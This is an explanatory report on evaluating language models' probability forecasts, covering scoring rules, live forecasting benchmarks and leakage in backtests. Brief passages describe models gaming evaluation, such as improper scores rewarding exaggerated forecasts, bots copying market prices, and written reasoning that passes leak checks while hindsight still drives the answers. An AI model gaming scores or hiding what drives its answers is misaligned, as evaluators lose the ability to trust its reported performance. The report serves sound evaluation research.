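# How to verify language models' probability forecasts when few events resolve

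## What it takes to check a probability forecast

Forecast verification is the practice of comparing forecasts with what later happened. Meteorologists have done it since the nineteenth century, and most of its vocabulary comes from them. Large language models can now give probabilities for questions about elections, wars or share prices, and several start-ups sell such forecasts. Alexander (2026) claims in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters already equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. Checking such a claim requires telling good probabilities from bad ones using little more than a list of what happened.

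One outcome is not enough to check a probability forecast, because it can contradict only a forecast of 0% or 100%. Suppose a forecaster gives a government a 30% chance of falling before June. If the government falls, the forecaster can fairly reply that events with a 30% chance happen quite often. If it survives, the forecast was on the right side of 50%, but so were forecasts of 5% and 45%. A single outcome does provide a little evidence about which of two forecasters is better. If a second forecaster had said 60%, the government's fall would be twice as probable under the second forecast as under the first. But a factor of two is weak evidence, and it often arises by luck.

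One can check probability forecasts only in groups. If a forecaster gives many events a 30% chance, about three in ten of them should happen. This check requires a lot of events. With ten independent events and a forecaster who is exactly right, one or fewer, or five or more, will happen about 30% of the time. With a hundred events, the count should fall between 21 and 39 in roughly 95% of cases, which is still too wide a range to tell a true 30% from a true 35%. With a thousand, the range narrows to about 272 to 328. Even then, the check can't show whether any particular forecast was right, because the group would pass just as well if half the events had a real chance of 10% and the other half a real chance of 50%.

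The direct way to check a probability forecast would be to replay the same situation many times and count the outcomes. Real events can't be replayed, but some simulated ones can. Alexander reports that staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasters, use Freeciv, a clone of the strategy game *Civilization*, because they can load a saved game repeatedly and see the whole distribution of outcomes.

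Counting frequencies also doesn't test whether forecasts distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, an expert group linked to the World Meteorological Organization, teaches its methods with an invented year of daily rain forecasts in which it rains on 105 of 365 days. Someone who forecast a 29% chance of rain every day that year would pass the frequency check almost perfectly without showing which days were more likely to be wet. Verification therefore needs a score that reflects both how closely the probabilities match observed frequencies and how well they separate wet days from dry ones.

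### Scoring rules

The most common such score is the Brier score. Write *f* for the forecast probability and *o* for the outcome, with *o* = 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score on one question is (*f* − *o*)², and a forecaster's Brier score is the mean of these over all questions. Lower is better, 0 is perfect, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. (Glenn Brier's original version of 1950 added up the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so some papers report figures twice as large.)

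The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is 0 for a perfect forecast and negative for anything else, so higher is better. Some authors flip the sign, so that lower is better.

For the forecast of 30%, the Brier score is 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it does not. The log score is ln 0.3 = −1.20 if it happens and ln 0.7 = −0.36 if it does not. The two scores agree fairly well about a moderate forecast like this one. They part ways over confident errors:

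| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, no event | Log, event happens | Log, no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | −1.20 | −0.36 |
| 1% | 0.980 | 0.0001 | −4.61 | −0.01 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.000001 | −6.91 | −0.001 |

When an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 0.1% chance scores less than 0.02 worse on the Brier scale than one who gave it 1%, and the worst possible Brier score is 1. On the log scale the difference is 2.3, and a forecast of 0% receives an infinite penalty.

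What the two scores share is that they are proper. A proper scoring rule is one whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports the probability it believes. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. Suppose the forecaster believes the chance is *p* and reports *q*. The score it should expect is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The term *p*(1 − *p*) comes from the uncertainty of the event, and the forecaster can't change it. The remaining term is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so only the honest report, *q* = *p*, gets the best expected score. Statisticians call a score with this property "strictly proper". The log score is also strictly proper. Its expected value is *p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*), and the slope of that in *q*, *p*/*q* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), is zero only at *q* = *p*.

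The same algebra also shows why evaluation needs so much data. If an event's true probability is 30%, a forecast of 30% has an expected Brier score of 0.21, and a forecast of 20% has an expected score of 0.22. The ten-point error raises the score by only 0.01 on average, while the 30% forecast's score on a single question is 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't.

Accuracy, the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, doesn't reward forecasters for reporting the exact probability they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 30% chance has the same expected accuracy, 70%, with any report from 0% to 49%. Accuracy still counts as proper under the looser textbook definition, which only requires honesty to tie for the best expected score. The strict property, under which honesty must beat every other report, is the useful one, and "proper" means that from here on. *LLM-as-a-Prophet*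 (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an event with a true chance of 60%, for which one forecaster says 60% and another says 100%. Both have an expected accuracy of 60%, although the first is exactly right and the second is badly overconfident. Their expected Brier scores differ, at 0.24 and 0.40 respectively.

Accuracy also depends heavily on how common the more frequent outcome is. In the invented year of rain forecasts, the forecaster is right on 304 of 365 days, or 83%, but someone who forecast "no rain" every day would have been right on 260 days, or 71%.

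Some scores that look reasonable favour dishonest forecasts. One is absolute error, the unsquared distance between forecast and outcome. A forecaster that believes an event has a 30% chance should expect an error of 0.42 if it reports 30%, but only 0.30 if it reports 0%. This matters even if a language model has no motive to game its score, because developers choose between versions of a system by their scores, and selecting on absolute error would favour versions that round every forecast to 0 or 1.

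It is easy to make a proper score improper by accident, because a transformation can keep forecasters in the same order and still change their incentives. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* proposed a friendlier version of the Brier score, the Brier Index, which takes the square root of the average Brier score, subtracts it from 1 and multiplies by 100. The institute first stated that the index was also strictly proper because it preserves the order of forecasters, but withdrew the statement in March 2026. With a single question, the square root undoes the squaring and leaves the absolute error, which rewards exaggerated forecasts. Over many questions the incentive to exaggerate becomes very small, so the mistake probably does little harm in practice.

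### Why weather services can verify, and what changes for a language model

A national weather service issues a probability of rain for a town every day. After a year it has 365 forecasts of the same kind of event, or 36,500 if it covers a hundred towns. It learns each outcome within days, usually from a rain gauge whose errors are small compared with the forecast's. Decades of records show how often it rains in each town in each month. The service can compare its forecasts with this frequency, the base rate, which meteorologists call "climatology".

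The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research recommends pooling forecasts over time and space in this way, but warns that pooled results mostly reflect the most common conditions in the sample, such as days without severe weather, and can hide poor forecasts of the rest. Splitting the sample by season or region helps, provided each part stays large enough. The group also recommends error bounds on the scores, especially for rare events. Meteorologists also run short of data on rare events such as tornadoes, but for ordinary weather they can usually collect plenty within a few months.

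Most questions that people put to language models lack these advantages. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, quotes a question from a recent test about whether hostilities between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 uniformed casualties between 2 June and 30 September 2025. Nobody will ask the same question tomorrow about a hundred other pairs of countries. To calculate a base rate, someone must first decide which past months and conflicts are comparable. Another question in the same test was whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. That question could take years to resolve, and the answer is very probably "no".

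Waiting for events to resolve is a particular problem because models become outdated quickly. Metaculus, a forecasting platform that also tests AI systems, ranks a model only on the forecasts it made in its first year of forecasting, since performance tends to fall as the training data ages. Many models will be retired before their long-range forecasts can be checked.

The questions in a test are also not all independent. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two pairs of events. Whether the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, reaches an all-time high is probably unrelated to whether Spain wins the World Cup, but it is closely related to whether the United States enters a recession. A single downturn can decide dozens of economic questions, which then give the evaluator far less evidence than the same number of independent questions would. Weather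 forecasts have this problem too, because one storm can hit several neighbouring towns, but the next storm soon provides new evidence.

Forecasts of past events can enlarge the sample if the model was not trained on the outcomes. A weather service can run a new physics-based model over decades of old weather and score the results. A language model, however, is trained on much of the internet, and that text may contain the answer to a question about last year.

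A rain forecast can be checked against a gauge, but the outcome of a question about casualties or company filings depends on a written rule and on how someone interprets it. When Metaculus compared AI systems with people in the spring of 2026, it had to leave out questions that it had annulled or could not clearly resolve.

On forecasting platforms, a question "resolves" when the platform settles its outcome, and this is called the question's "resolution". In meteorology, "resolution" is a quality of forecasts: the ability to sort events into groups that turn out to have different frequencies. Yang and colleagues use the word both ways in one paper, for the moment an event's outcome becomes known and for a component of the Brier score. From here on, this report uses "resolve" only for questions and calls the meteorologists' quantity the "resolution term".

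### How three live benchmarks collect their questions

A benchmark is a standard test that developers use to compare systems. The benchmarks below are live, meaning that the organisers collect forecasts before the outcomes exist, so no training text can contain those outcomes. However, the organisers must keep finding new questions and then wait for them to resolve.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a round of the benchmark ForecastBench every two weeks. Karger and colleagues launched it with 1,000 questions per round, half of which combined two questions and required a probability for each combination of outcomes. The institute has since simplified it. According to Bastani and colleagues, each round now has 500 yes/no questions, 250 from forecasting platforms and 250 from data series. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found the same split in the benchmark's published material in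 August 2026.

The 250 "market questions" come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Some of these are prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price can serve as a probability. Others combine forecasts from their users. Software generates the 250 "dataset questions" by filling in templates from sources such as Wikipedia, Yahoo! Finance, the FRED collection of economic statistics and ACLED, a database of political violence and protest. A typical question is whether the Philippines will have more riots over a coming 30-day period than its average for the past year. Each market question takes one forecast, while a dataset question can take up to eight, for dates from one week to ten years ahead.

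Dataset questions are about as close as this field comes to daily rain forecasts. Their template repeats, each series has a history from which to compute a base rate, and the questions with the shortest horizon resolve in a week. They may also be less interesting than market questions, which the Forecasting Research Institute argues, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, are in some ways the better test of human-like skill because they often call for judgment about novel, one-off events. Good Judgment's reply, *Not So Fast*, disputes how clean the division is. The institute's own examples of market questions included whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record and whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, and databases hold a good deal of relevant information on both. Good Judgment has a stake because it sells human forecasts,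 but the examples do seem to support its point.

The timing of a round affects what its scores mean. The institute draws up the questions ten days before forecasts are due, which leaves time to survey people. Under the original design, teams with language models received the questions only 24 hours before the deadline. On the main leaderboard, which allows search tools and other aids, forecasters also see the market's probability from when the institute drew up the questions. The human comparison comes from a 2024 survey of members of the public and superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments) on 200 of the questions. In July 2026 the institute announced a new round with superforecasters for that autumn, along with questions answered with a range of values instead of a yes or no.

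**FutureEval**, Metaculus's benchmark, is built around tournaments in which outside developers enter "bots", programs that use one or more language models to research a question and submit a forecast without human help. Metaculus (2026) describes three tournaments a year, each with 300 to 500 questions, some written for the tournament and some taken from the main Metaculus site. Questions are yes/no, multiple-choice or numeric. For a numeric question, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, a bot must submit a whole probability distribution. Scores are based on differences between forecasters' log scores.

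Metaculus selects a team of professional forecasters to answer a subset of the bots' questions. In the spring 2026 season, it scored the bots on 297 questions and compared them with ten professionals on 99, hiding the professionals' forecasts so that no bot could copy them. The following season again had ten professionals, with 274 bots (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Metaculus also runs many models itself with one fixed prompt, which separates the model's quality from the developer's ingenuity. It holds a small automated tournament of about 60 questions every two weeks.

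People write and select most of the tournament questions, favoring events of global importance and largely avoiding entertainment. A record on these questions is therefore more relevant to real decisions than a record on celebrity news would be. But each season's questions have to resolve within months, so the tournaments provide little evidence about forecasts for five years ahead. Experts' time is also scarce, and the comparison with professionals uses about a hundred questions a season.

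Prophet Arena, a benchmark that began at the University of Chicago, takes its questions from Kalshi, an American prediction market. Yang and colleagues add 20 events a day, chosen for popularity, variety and how often similar events recur. The University of Chicago's *Breaking New Ground in Machine Learning and AI* also mentions high trading volume and liquidity as criteria. Every model receives the same news reports and current market prices, so differences in their forecasts should come from how they use the information rather than how well they search. The organisers ask for forecasts at several times before an event resolves and discard any from the last three hours, when access to breaking news matters more than reasoning.

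Kalshi's customers determine which events a test can draw on. Of the 1,367 events that had resolved by the paper's cutoff in October 2025, 76% were about sports, 8% about entertainment and 7% about politics. Each event contains one or more yes/no markets. For example, the event "Who will win the NBA championship?" has a separate market for each team. The 1,367 events contained 72,136 markets, or about 53 per event. Counting markets greatly overstates the amount of evidence, because once one team has won the title, every other team's market must resolve "no". Yang and colleagues average the Brier score within each event before averaging across events, which gives a championship with thirty teams the same weight as a single yes/no question.

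## Choosing questions whose answers the model cannot know

ForecastBench, FutureEval and Prophet Arena use questions about future events, so the models cannot know the answers, but scoring has to wait until the events resolve. The alternative is a backtest, a test on past events in which the model should use only what people knew beforehand. A backtest gives results within hours, and developers can repeat it after every change to their system. Its weakness is leakage, which occurs when information from after the forecast date reaches the forecaster. This can happen by several routes, some hard to notice.

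The wait for answers is shortest when events follow each other quickly. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, had four models forecast all 104 matches and submitted their paper the day after the final. Most questions take longer. According to *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026), each attempt to improve a system on a live benchmark means waiting days or weeks. A live test also can't be repeated, so a model released in December can't fairly join a round that closed in June, because its training data may contain the answers. Even in a live test, a model with a search tool can look up a market's price and copy it.

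Some developers use both designs. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, reports in *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) that it did most of its development on resolved questions but treats live tournaments as the "test of record". A backtest with inflated scores may still be good enough for development, because two versions of one system may gain equally from a leak. But a version that runs more searches may gain more, since it has more chances to find a page that reveals the answer.

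### Why weather services can rerun the past

Meteorologists test a physical model on past weather by loading the observations for, say, 1 March 1995 and letting the model compute the following days from equations for motion, heat and moisture. This test, called a reforecast or hindcast, works because the equations contain no record of March 1995. Modellers do tune some constants against past weather, so the test isn't fully independent of it, but a few constants can't store decades of daily rainfall.

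A language model's training text contains records of how past events turned out, and these can influence its forecasts. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, gave Llama 2-70B the text of companies' earnings calls from September to November 2019 and asked what risks the companies would face in 2020. The term "COVID-19", which did not exist when the calls took place, appeared in 6.8% of the answers. In another test, a model picked the winners of close elections to the US House of Representatives from the candidates' biographies. In elections decided by margins of 0.5% to 2%, which researchers usually treat as unpredictable, it was right 70–80% of the time.

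Telling the model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the problem. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 questions from Metaculus and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. All nine still did better on questions that had resolved before their training data ended than on questions that resolved afterwards. The instruction removed only 48% of this gap. The remaining gap was larger for models trained to reason at length than for the others (0.097 against 0.067 on the Brier scale), although 98.8% of their written reasoning passed a check for references to later events. An evaluator therefore can't rule out leakage by reading the reasoning.

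Part of the gap could exist because the later questions were harder. To check this, Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered most or all of that quarter, had a Brier score of 0.136, compared with 0.204 for GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September. On questions that neither model could have seen resolved, their scores were close, at 0.23 and 0.21. This is good evidence of leakage, but the difference doesn't measure leakage alone, because DeepSeek-V3.2 also had more recent background knowledge.

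Hiding names and dates is another imperfect fix. When Sarkar and Vafa removed company names from passages of the earnings calls, language models could still identify 70% of the companies.

Evaluators could use the weather service's method again if they had a model trained only on text from before a set date. FutureSearch credits the AI researcher Owain Evans with proposing to train a model on data up to 2019 and see whether it can predict things like Covid-19. Several such models already exist. Sarkar and Vafa recommend a family called StoriesLM, and *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) mentions DatedGPT, which comes in yearly versions, and Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model whose knowledge stops at 1930. With a series of these models, evaluators could test forecasts across many elections and recessions, instead of the one or two that have happened since a current model's training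 ended.

Training a large model from scratch for each date is expensive, and in 2024 the dated models were much smaller than the leading ones. Developers must also choose the training text without hindsight. If they collect 2015 articles only about companies that still exist today, the collection reveals that those companies survived. The results also describe the dated model rather than the current one, and Zhang and Stadie (2026) point out in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that a model old enough to have seen none of the answers is too outdated to stand in for the current one. Dated models therefore seem better suited to testing methods, such as ways of combining forecasts, than to certifying a particular product.

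### Questions that could have resolved only one way

Without dated models, evaluators must find questions that resolved after a model's training ended, and the way they select those questions can reveal the answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. An evaluator looking for resolved questions in 2025 would find this one, with the answer "no". She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have resolved by 2025 only if the answer was "no". A forecaster who knew the date of the test could work that out without knowing anything about her health.

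Such questions are fairly common in published backtests. For *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), Danny Halawi and colleagues collected questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. One was whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. It could only have resolved by January 2024 if the answer was "yes". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset had resolved early. In PROPHET, a 2025 dataset by Zhengwei Tao and colleagues, the share was at least 10%.

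These questions distort scores even if the forecaster doesn't notice the pattern. Suppose a benchmark asks 100 questions about whether something will happen within five years, and each event has a 4% chance of happening in any given year. The correct forecast for each question is 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18%. After one year, about four questions have resolved "yes". The rest are still open, because they can't resolve "no" until the five years are over. An evaluator who scores the resolved questions at that point sees only "yes" answers.

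| Forecast on every question | Brier score after one year (about 4 resolved) | Brier score after five years (all 100 resolved) |
|---|---|---|
| 18% (correct) | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.66 |

After one year, the correct forecaster looks far worse than someone who always says 50%, and the absurd forecast of 90% looks almost perfect. Waiting four years doesn't help, because the roughly 15 questions that have resolved by then are all "yes". The roughly 82 "no" answers all come on the last day.

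Even a small share of such questions can matter. If 3.8% of a dataset's questions are like this example, forecasting 90% instead of 18% on them improves the average Brier score by about 0.025. Halawi and colleagues described a difference of 0.02 as large.

The remedy is to score a question only if every possible answer could have been known by the scoring date. For a question with a deadline, the deadline must have passed and the data needed to resolve it must be available. Questions that resolve early are held until then and scored together with those that ran to the same deadline. The same rule applies to live tests, whose organisers often want to publish a ranking before all the questions have resolved.

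The drawback is that long-range questions are excluded until their deadlines pass. Evaluators can recover some of the lost information by asking for separate probabilities for several dates, as ForecastBench does with its dataset questions. In the example, they could also ask whether each event will happen within one year. The correct forecast is then 4%, and after one year it has a Brier score of 0.04, against 0.78 for a forecast of 90%. These scores don't measure the quality of the forecaster's five-year probabilities. Some benchmarks instead give open questions a provisional score based on a stand-in for the outcome, such as the current market price, which has its own problems.

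### Questions written with hindsight

To get more questions, some researchers have language models write them from news articles after the event. But newspapers mostly report things that happened. Paleka and colleagues quote a question from a dataset by Hui Dai and colleagues about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on one particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked this in October, so the odd detail reveals that the answer is "yes". Paleka and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of the dataset's questions are this specific, though they call the estimate subjective.

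They also measured how well a model could answer from such clues alone. They took DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021 that could not have known the events, trained it without any search on the earlier questions in a dataset, and tested it on the later ones. Its accuracy on Dai and colleagues' questions was about 80%. The paper's main text gives this figure for yes/no questions, while its appendix gives it for questions with four options, where guessing would get 25%. Either way, the wording alone was enough to answer most of the questions correctly. When the researchers generated new four-option questions with a more recent model and better prompts, accuracy fell to 55%, still more than twice the guessing rate. On yes/no questions from Metaculus and Manifold, where guessing gets 50%, accuracy was 55% and 59%, respectively.

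Generating questions from news articles also misses some questions. For example, someone in 2024 could reasonably have asked what a company's revenue would be in the third quarter of 2025. If the company closed in early 2025, the answer is zero, but few reporters will write about its third quarter, so the program is unlikely to generate this question.

A partial remedy is to add a slightly altered copy of each question with the opposite answer, which balances the answers but leaves the questions strangely specific. It is safer to use only questions that people published before the event, but these are fewer and odder. On Manifold, more than half of the questions that resolved in each month of late 2024 had fewer than 12 forecasters, and some were about whether their author would lift weights that day.

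### Search results from after the forecast date

Serious forecasters look things up, so a realistic backtest needs a search tool that returns only what was available at the time. Google and DuckDuckGo let users restrict results by date, and many published backtests relied on these filters. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested them on about 390 resolved Metaculus questions, collecting around 100 pages per question with the filter set to the day the question opened. A language model then graded each page for information from after that day. For 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page directly revealed the answer. The model's grades matched those of human annotators on 76% of 134 sampled pages, so these percentages are approximate.

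Later information got past the filters in four main ways:

- Publishers update old pages. A database of missile tests, first published in 2017, listed launches up to 2023.
- Old articles have new surroundings. Beside a 2016 article about North Korea, a box of related stories mentioned a missile launch in December 2023, which answered the question.
- Some pages give a wrong date. One that claimed its last update was in 2020 mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023.
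- Omissions can be informative. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that runs to 2025 without mentioning a war implies that there was no war by 2024.

El Lahib and colleagues tested a forecasting model on 93 yes/no questions for which Google had returned at least one revealing page. Its Brier score was 0.242 when it was given only clean pages, about the same as without search, and 0.108 when it was given only pages with major leaks. This test is close to a worst case, because in a normal backtest the few revealing pages (2.6 per question on average) are mixed with dozens of harmless ones. Still, an improvement of 0.13 is several times larger than the usual differences between good forecasters.

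A second model can screen the results and discard pages with later information, but it will miss some. Paleka and colleagues also point out a less obvious bias. A page may have contained evidence for the wrong answer before its publisher updated it. A real forecaster would have read that evidence, but the backtested one doesn't, so its score is too good. *OracleProto* (2026), a backtest of 27 model configurations on 300 questions, combines date limits with leak detection and still reports the remaining risk of leakage as one of its results.

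A search engine's ranking can reveal later events even when every page it returns is old. Google ranks pages from 2019 with today's software, which reflects what people have since found important. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, the city's Institute of Virology featured prominently. A search for "jan 6" limited to before 2020 returned pages about American politics, including one on how the Electoral College works. The researchers describe such cases as strong hints rather than proof, since nobody can rerun the Google of 2018 for comparison. A forecaster can learn from the ranking which of many obscure facts will turn out to matter, which may help a lot on questions about surprises.

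Evaluators can solve the problem of bad dates by searching a frozen archive, a collection of pages saved at the time. To avoid biased ranking, they also need a search method that contains no later knowledge, such as simple word counting or a language model older than the events. FutureSearch built a backtest from saved pages but used live Google results to rank them, which, as El Lahib and colleagues note, leaves the ranking problem unsolved. An archive omits most of the web, and older ranking methods find less of what is there, so a backtest built this way may underrate a system that would do well with a modern search engine.

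### Training cutoffs, and measuring what leaks past them

Developers usually publish a "knowledge cutoff" date for each model to warn users about outdated answers. The model's training data should contain nothing from after that date, but the model may still know the answers to questions that resolved later. The date may refer only to the main stage of training, and the examples of good answers that developers collect for later stages can contain newer facts.

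Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. They asked it when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, and it replied that it knew of no such meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This may have been a guess, because newspapers were already discussing a possible visit in October. A company's standing instructions to its chatbot can also reveal events after the cutoff. The instructions for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

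It is safest to use only questions that resolve after a model's release date, because its weights normally don't change after that. A less safe alternative is to use questions that resolve at least a few months after the stated training cutoff. Both rules shorten the period from which evaluators can take questions, which is already shrinking as developers train on more recent data and replace models sooner. A short period leaves fewer questions and no long-range ones.

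Evaluators often check for leakage by comparing a model's scores on questions from before and after its cutoff. If it does much better on the older ones, they suspect that it remembers the answers. Zhang and Stadie found that this check is unreliable. They scored five leading models only on ForecastBench questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorised an answer, and split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half. Four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half, by up to 0.061 on the Brier scale, probably because their knowledge of the world becomes more outdated as time passes after the cutoff. This knowledge is legitimate, but it produces the same pattern as leakage. Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't prove that a backtest is free of leakage either, because a leak can be hidden if the older questions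 are harder.

Even a vague memory of the outcome helps a lot. Zhang and Stadie describe leakage as pulling the honest forecast *h* part of the way towards the outcome *o*. If *w* is the fraction of the distance, the leaked forecast is

*f* = (1 − *w*)*h* + *wo*.

Leakage multiplies the error by (1 − *w*) and the Brier score by (1 − *w*)², so it removes a share *w*(2 − *w*) of the score. With *w* = 0.5, that share is 75%. For example, if the honest forecast is 30% and the event happens, the honest Brier score is 0.49. A model that moves halfway to the truth says 65% and gets 0.12. The formula also implies that leakage helps most on questions with surprising answers, where the honest error is large and a good forecaster would most like to stand out.

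To test this, the researchers trained two copies of one model on text that included made-up news reports about the questions. The text was the same for both, except that only one copy's reports stated the outcomes. One such report per question improved that copy's Brier score by about 0.01 relative to the other, and 64 reports improved it by 0.063. The formula predicted the size of the effect fairly well, except on the hardest questions, where it predicted too large an effect.

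To test real models, Zhang and Stadie look for a sudden jump in performance exactly at the cutoff. A model's general knowledge should fade gradually, whereas memorised answers should stop all at once. Comparing the model with others that have a different cutoff helps to remove the effect of other changes over time. They found one significant jump, of 0.078, for GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cutoff, when they compared its forecasts with those that related models had made in real time. In a separate comparison with models from other developers, neither GPT-5.5 nor three other leading models showed a significant jump at its own cutoff. This is only mildly reassuring, because the test could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.05 to 0.11, and a much smaller leak could reorder a leaderboard.

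### How the claims of 2024 fared

Four papers from 2024 reported that language models could forecast about as well as people or better, and most illustrate at least one of these problems. FutureSearch published a critique of all four that September. The company disclosed that it had a stake in the matter, because much of its own work would be obsolete if a simple chatbot could forecast at a superhuman level. It withdrew one criticism after a reader pointed out that it had misread a paper.

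Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues combined the forecasts of 12 models and concluded that the combined forecasts were as accurate as a human crowd's. They used 31 questions and counted two forecasters as equivalent if their Brier scores differed by no more than 0.081. The human crowd scored 0.19, and someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25, so this standard would count those two as equivalent as well. The study could therefore hardly have detected a difference between the models and the crowd.

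Halawi and colleagues wrote that their system "nears" the crowd. Its Brier score was 0.179, against the crowd's 0.149. FutureSearch considered their paper the best of the four and objected mainly to its title and summary. The system beat the crowd when it could choose which questions to answer, an interesting result but on an easier task.

Elvis Hsieh and colleagues compared their system's forecasts with Manifold prices from 15 April 2024. The system made its forecasts later, relying on Google's date filter to prevent leaks. The comparison is weak evidence, given what El Lahib and colleagues later found about that filter.

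*LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*, by Long Phan and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, claimed that a system built from two GPT-4o prompts and a basic search forecast better than a human crowd. Halawi reported that the system did worse on a different set of questions, and critics found signs that later information had leaked into the original test. The system also beat the crowd only after the researchers adjusted its probabilities with a formula they did not apply to the human forecasts.

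In 2024 FutureSearch thought it very unlikely that any fully automated forecaster came close to the Metaculus crowd or the site's top 2% of forecasters. Two years later, it reported that its own agent outperformed the median superforecaster on ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions whose answers nobody can know in advance. The early papers may have been right about where the technology was heading, but their tests could not show that automated forecasters had already reached that level.

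### Replaying the past from frozen archives

Newer backtests take more care over search. *Hindcast* uses an archive of 18.3 million timestamped Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026. Ye, Dineen and colleagues took 216 resolved yes/no questions from Polymarket and gave each a forecast date, usually the last day of the archive. The database returns only posts and comments written before that date. A model could still have memorised the answers in training, so the researchers used nine freely downloadable models that were older than the events.

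Access to the archive improved the Brier score of eight of the nine models. Qwen3-32B did best, going from 0.234 to 0.179. Reddit improved forecasts on sports and awards but worsened them on entertainment, where most questions asked whether a given song would top the Billboard chart. Most songs don't, and models without search usually predicted that. With search, they found posts from enthusiastic fans and raised their forecasts.

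These results are hard to generalise because of how the team selected the questions. They kept only questions for which a language model, told the correct answer, judged that Reddit contained strong evidence, which favours questions on which searching Reddit helps. They also balanced the answers to 106 "yes" and 110 "no", although 83% of the original pool had resolved "no". This penalises a forecaster for knowing how rarely such events happen. A forecaster who put 17% on every question would have a Brier score of 0.14 on the original pool but 0.35 on the balanced set, where always saying 50% would score 0.25 (lower is better).

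*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is larger and includes leading commercial models. The researchers built an archive of 18.8 million news articles and tested 12 models on 230 Polymarket events that opened and closed between March and May 2026. The models forecast each event on at least three dates, and each time could read only articles dated up to then. The researchers took each article's date from its page where possible, and for the remaining 13% used the time the archive saved the page. Because a publisher could have rewritten an article before the archive saved it, they also had a language model check for leaked outcomes and dropped any event it flagged. Both this archive and *Hindcast*'s rank articles with a language model from 2025, so the rankings shouldn't reflect knowledge of how events in 2026 turned out.

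All 12 models forecast better with the archive than without it. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a Brier score of 0.546, compared with 0.498 for the market's own prices and 0.771 for spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers. (Scores are on Brier's original 0-to-2 scale, where lower is better.) Only models with search improved as an event drew closer, as one would expect if the archive supplied real evidence.

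The models may still have learned some answers in training. GPT-5.6 Sol has a stated cutoff of 16 February 2026, two weeks before the test period began, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in May, during the test period. Neither would pass if evaluators used the release date as the limit or left a gap of several months. But leakage would have made the models look better, and all of them still did worse than the market, so the finding that the market beat them is fairly safe, though the ranking among the models is less so.

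The selection of events is another concern. The researchers kept only 230 of the 13,920 events in the test period, mostly because the others were too short or had too little trading. One filter removed events for which the market had priced the correct answer as almost certain throughout, which excludes some of the market's best forecasts. Another kept events with small price movements only if the price had moved towards the correct answer, which probably favours the market. Both filters require knowing the outcomes. Requiring an event to close within the window may also bring back the early-resolution problem, if some markets closed because the event happened months before the deadline.

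In WorldFork, a language model writes out several branching versions of how a situation might develop and derives a probability from them. Wen and Gui tested it on 24 past events with masked descriptions in *From Forecast Scores to Auditable Benchmarks*. Changing how the system creates branches improved its Brier score from 0.282 to 0.214, but with so few events the improvement could easily be luck (*p* = 0.064), and it was one of several comparisons. Wen and Gui call the numbers "descriptive stress-test evidence" and acknowledge that masking only partly controls leakage.

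According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), nobody yet knows how well scores from replayed archives agree with scores from live tests. An evaluator could find out by entering a set of models in a live round, archiving the news available at the time, and using that archive to run the same models on the same questions a few months later.

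## Choosing the forecast to beat

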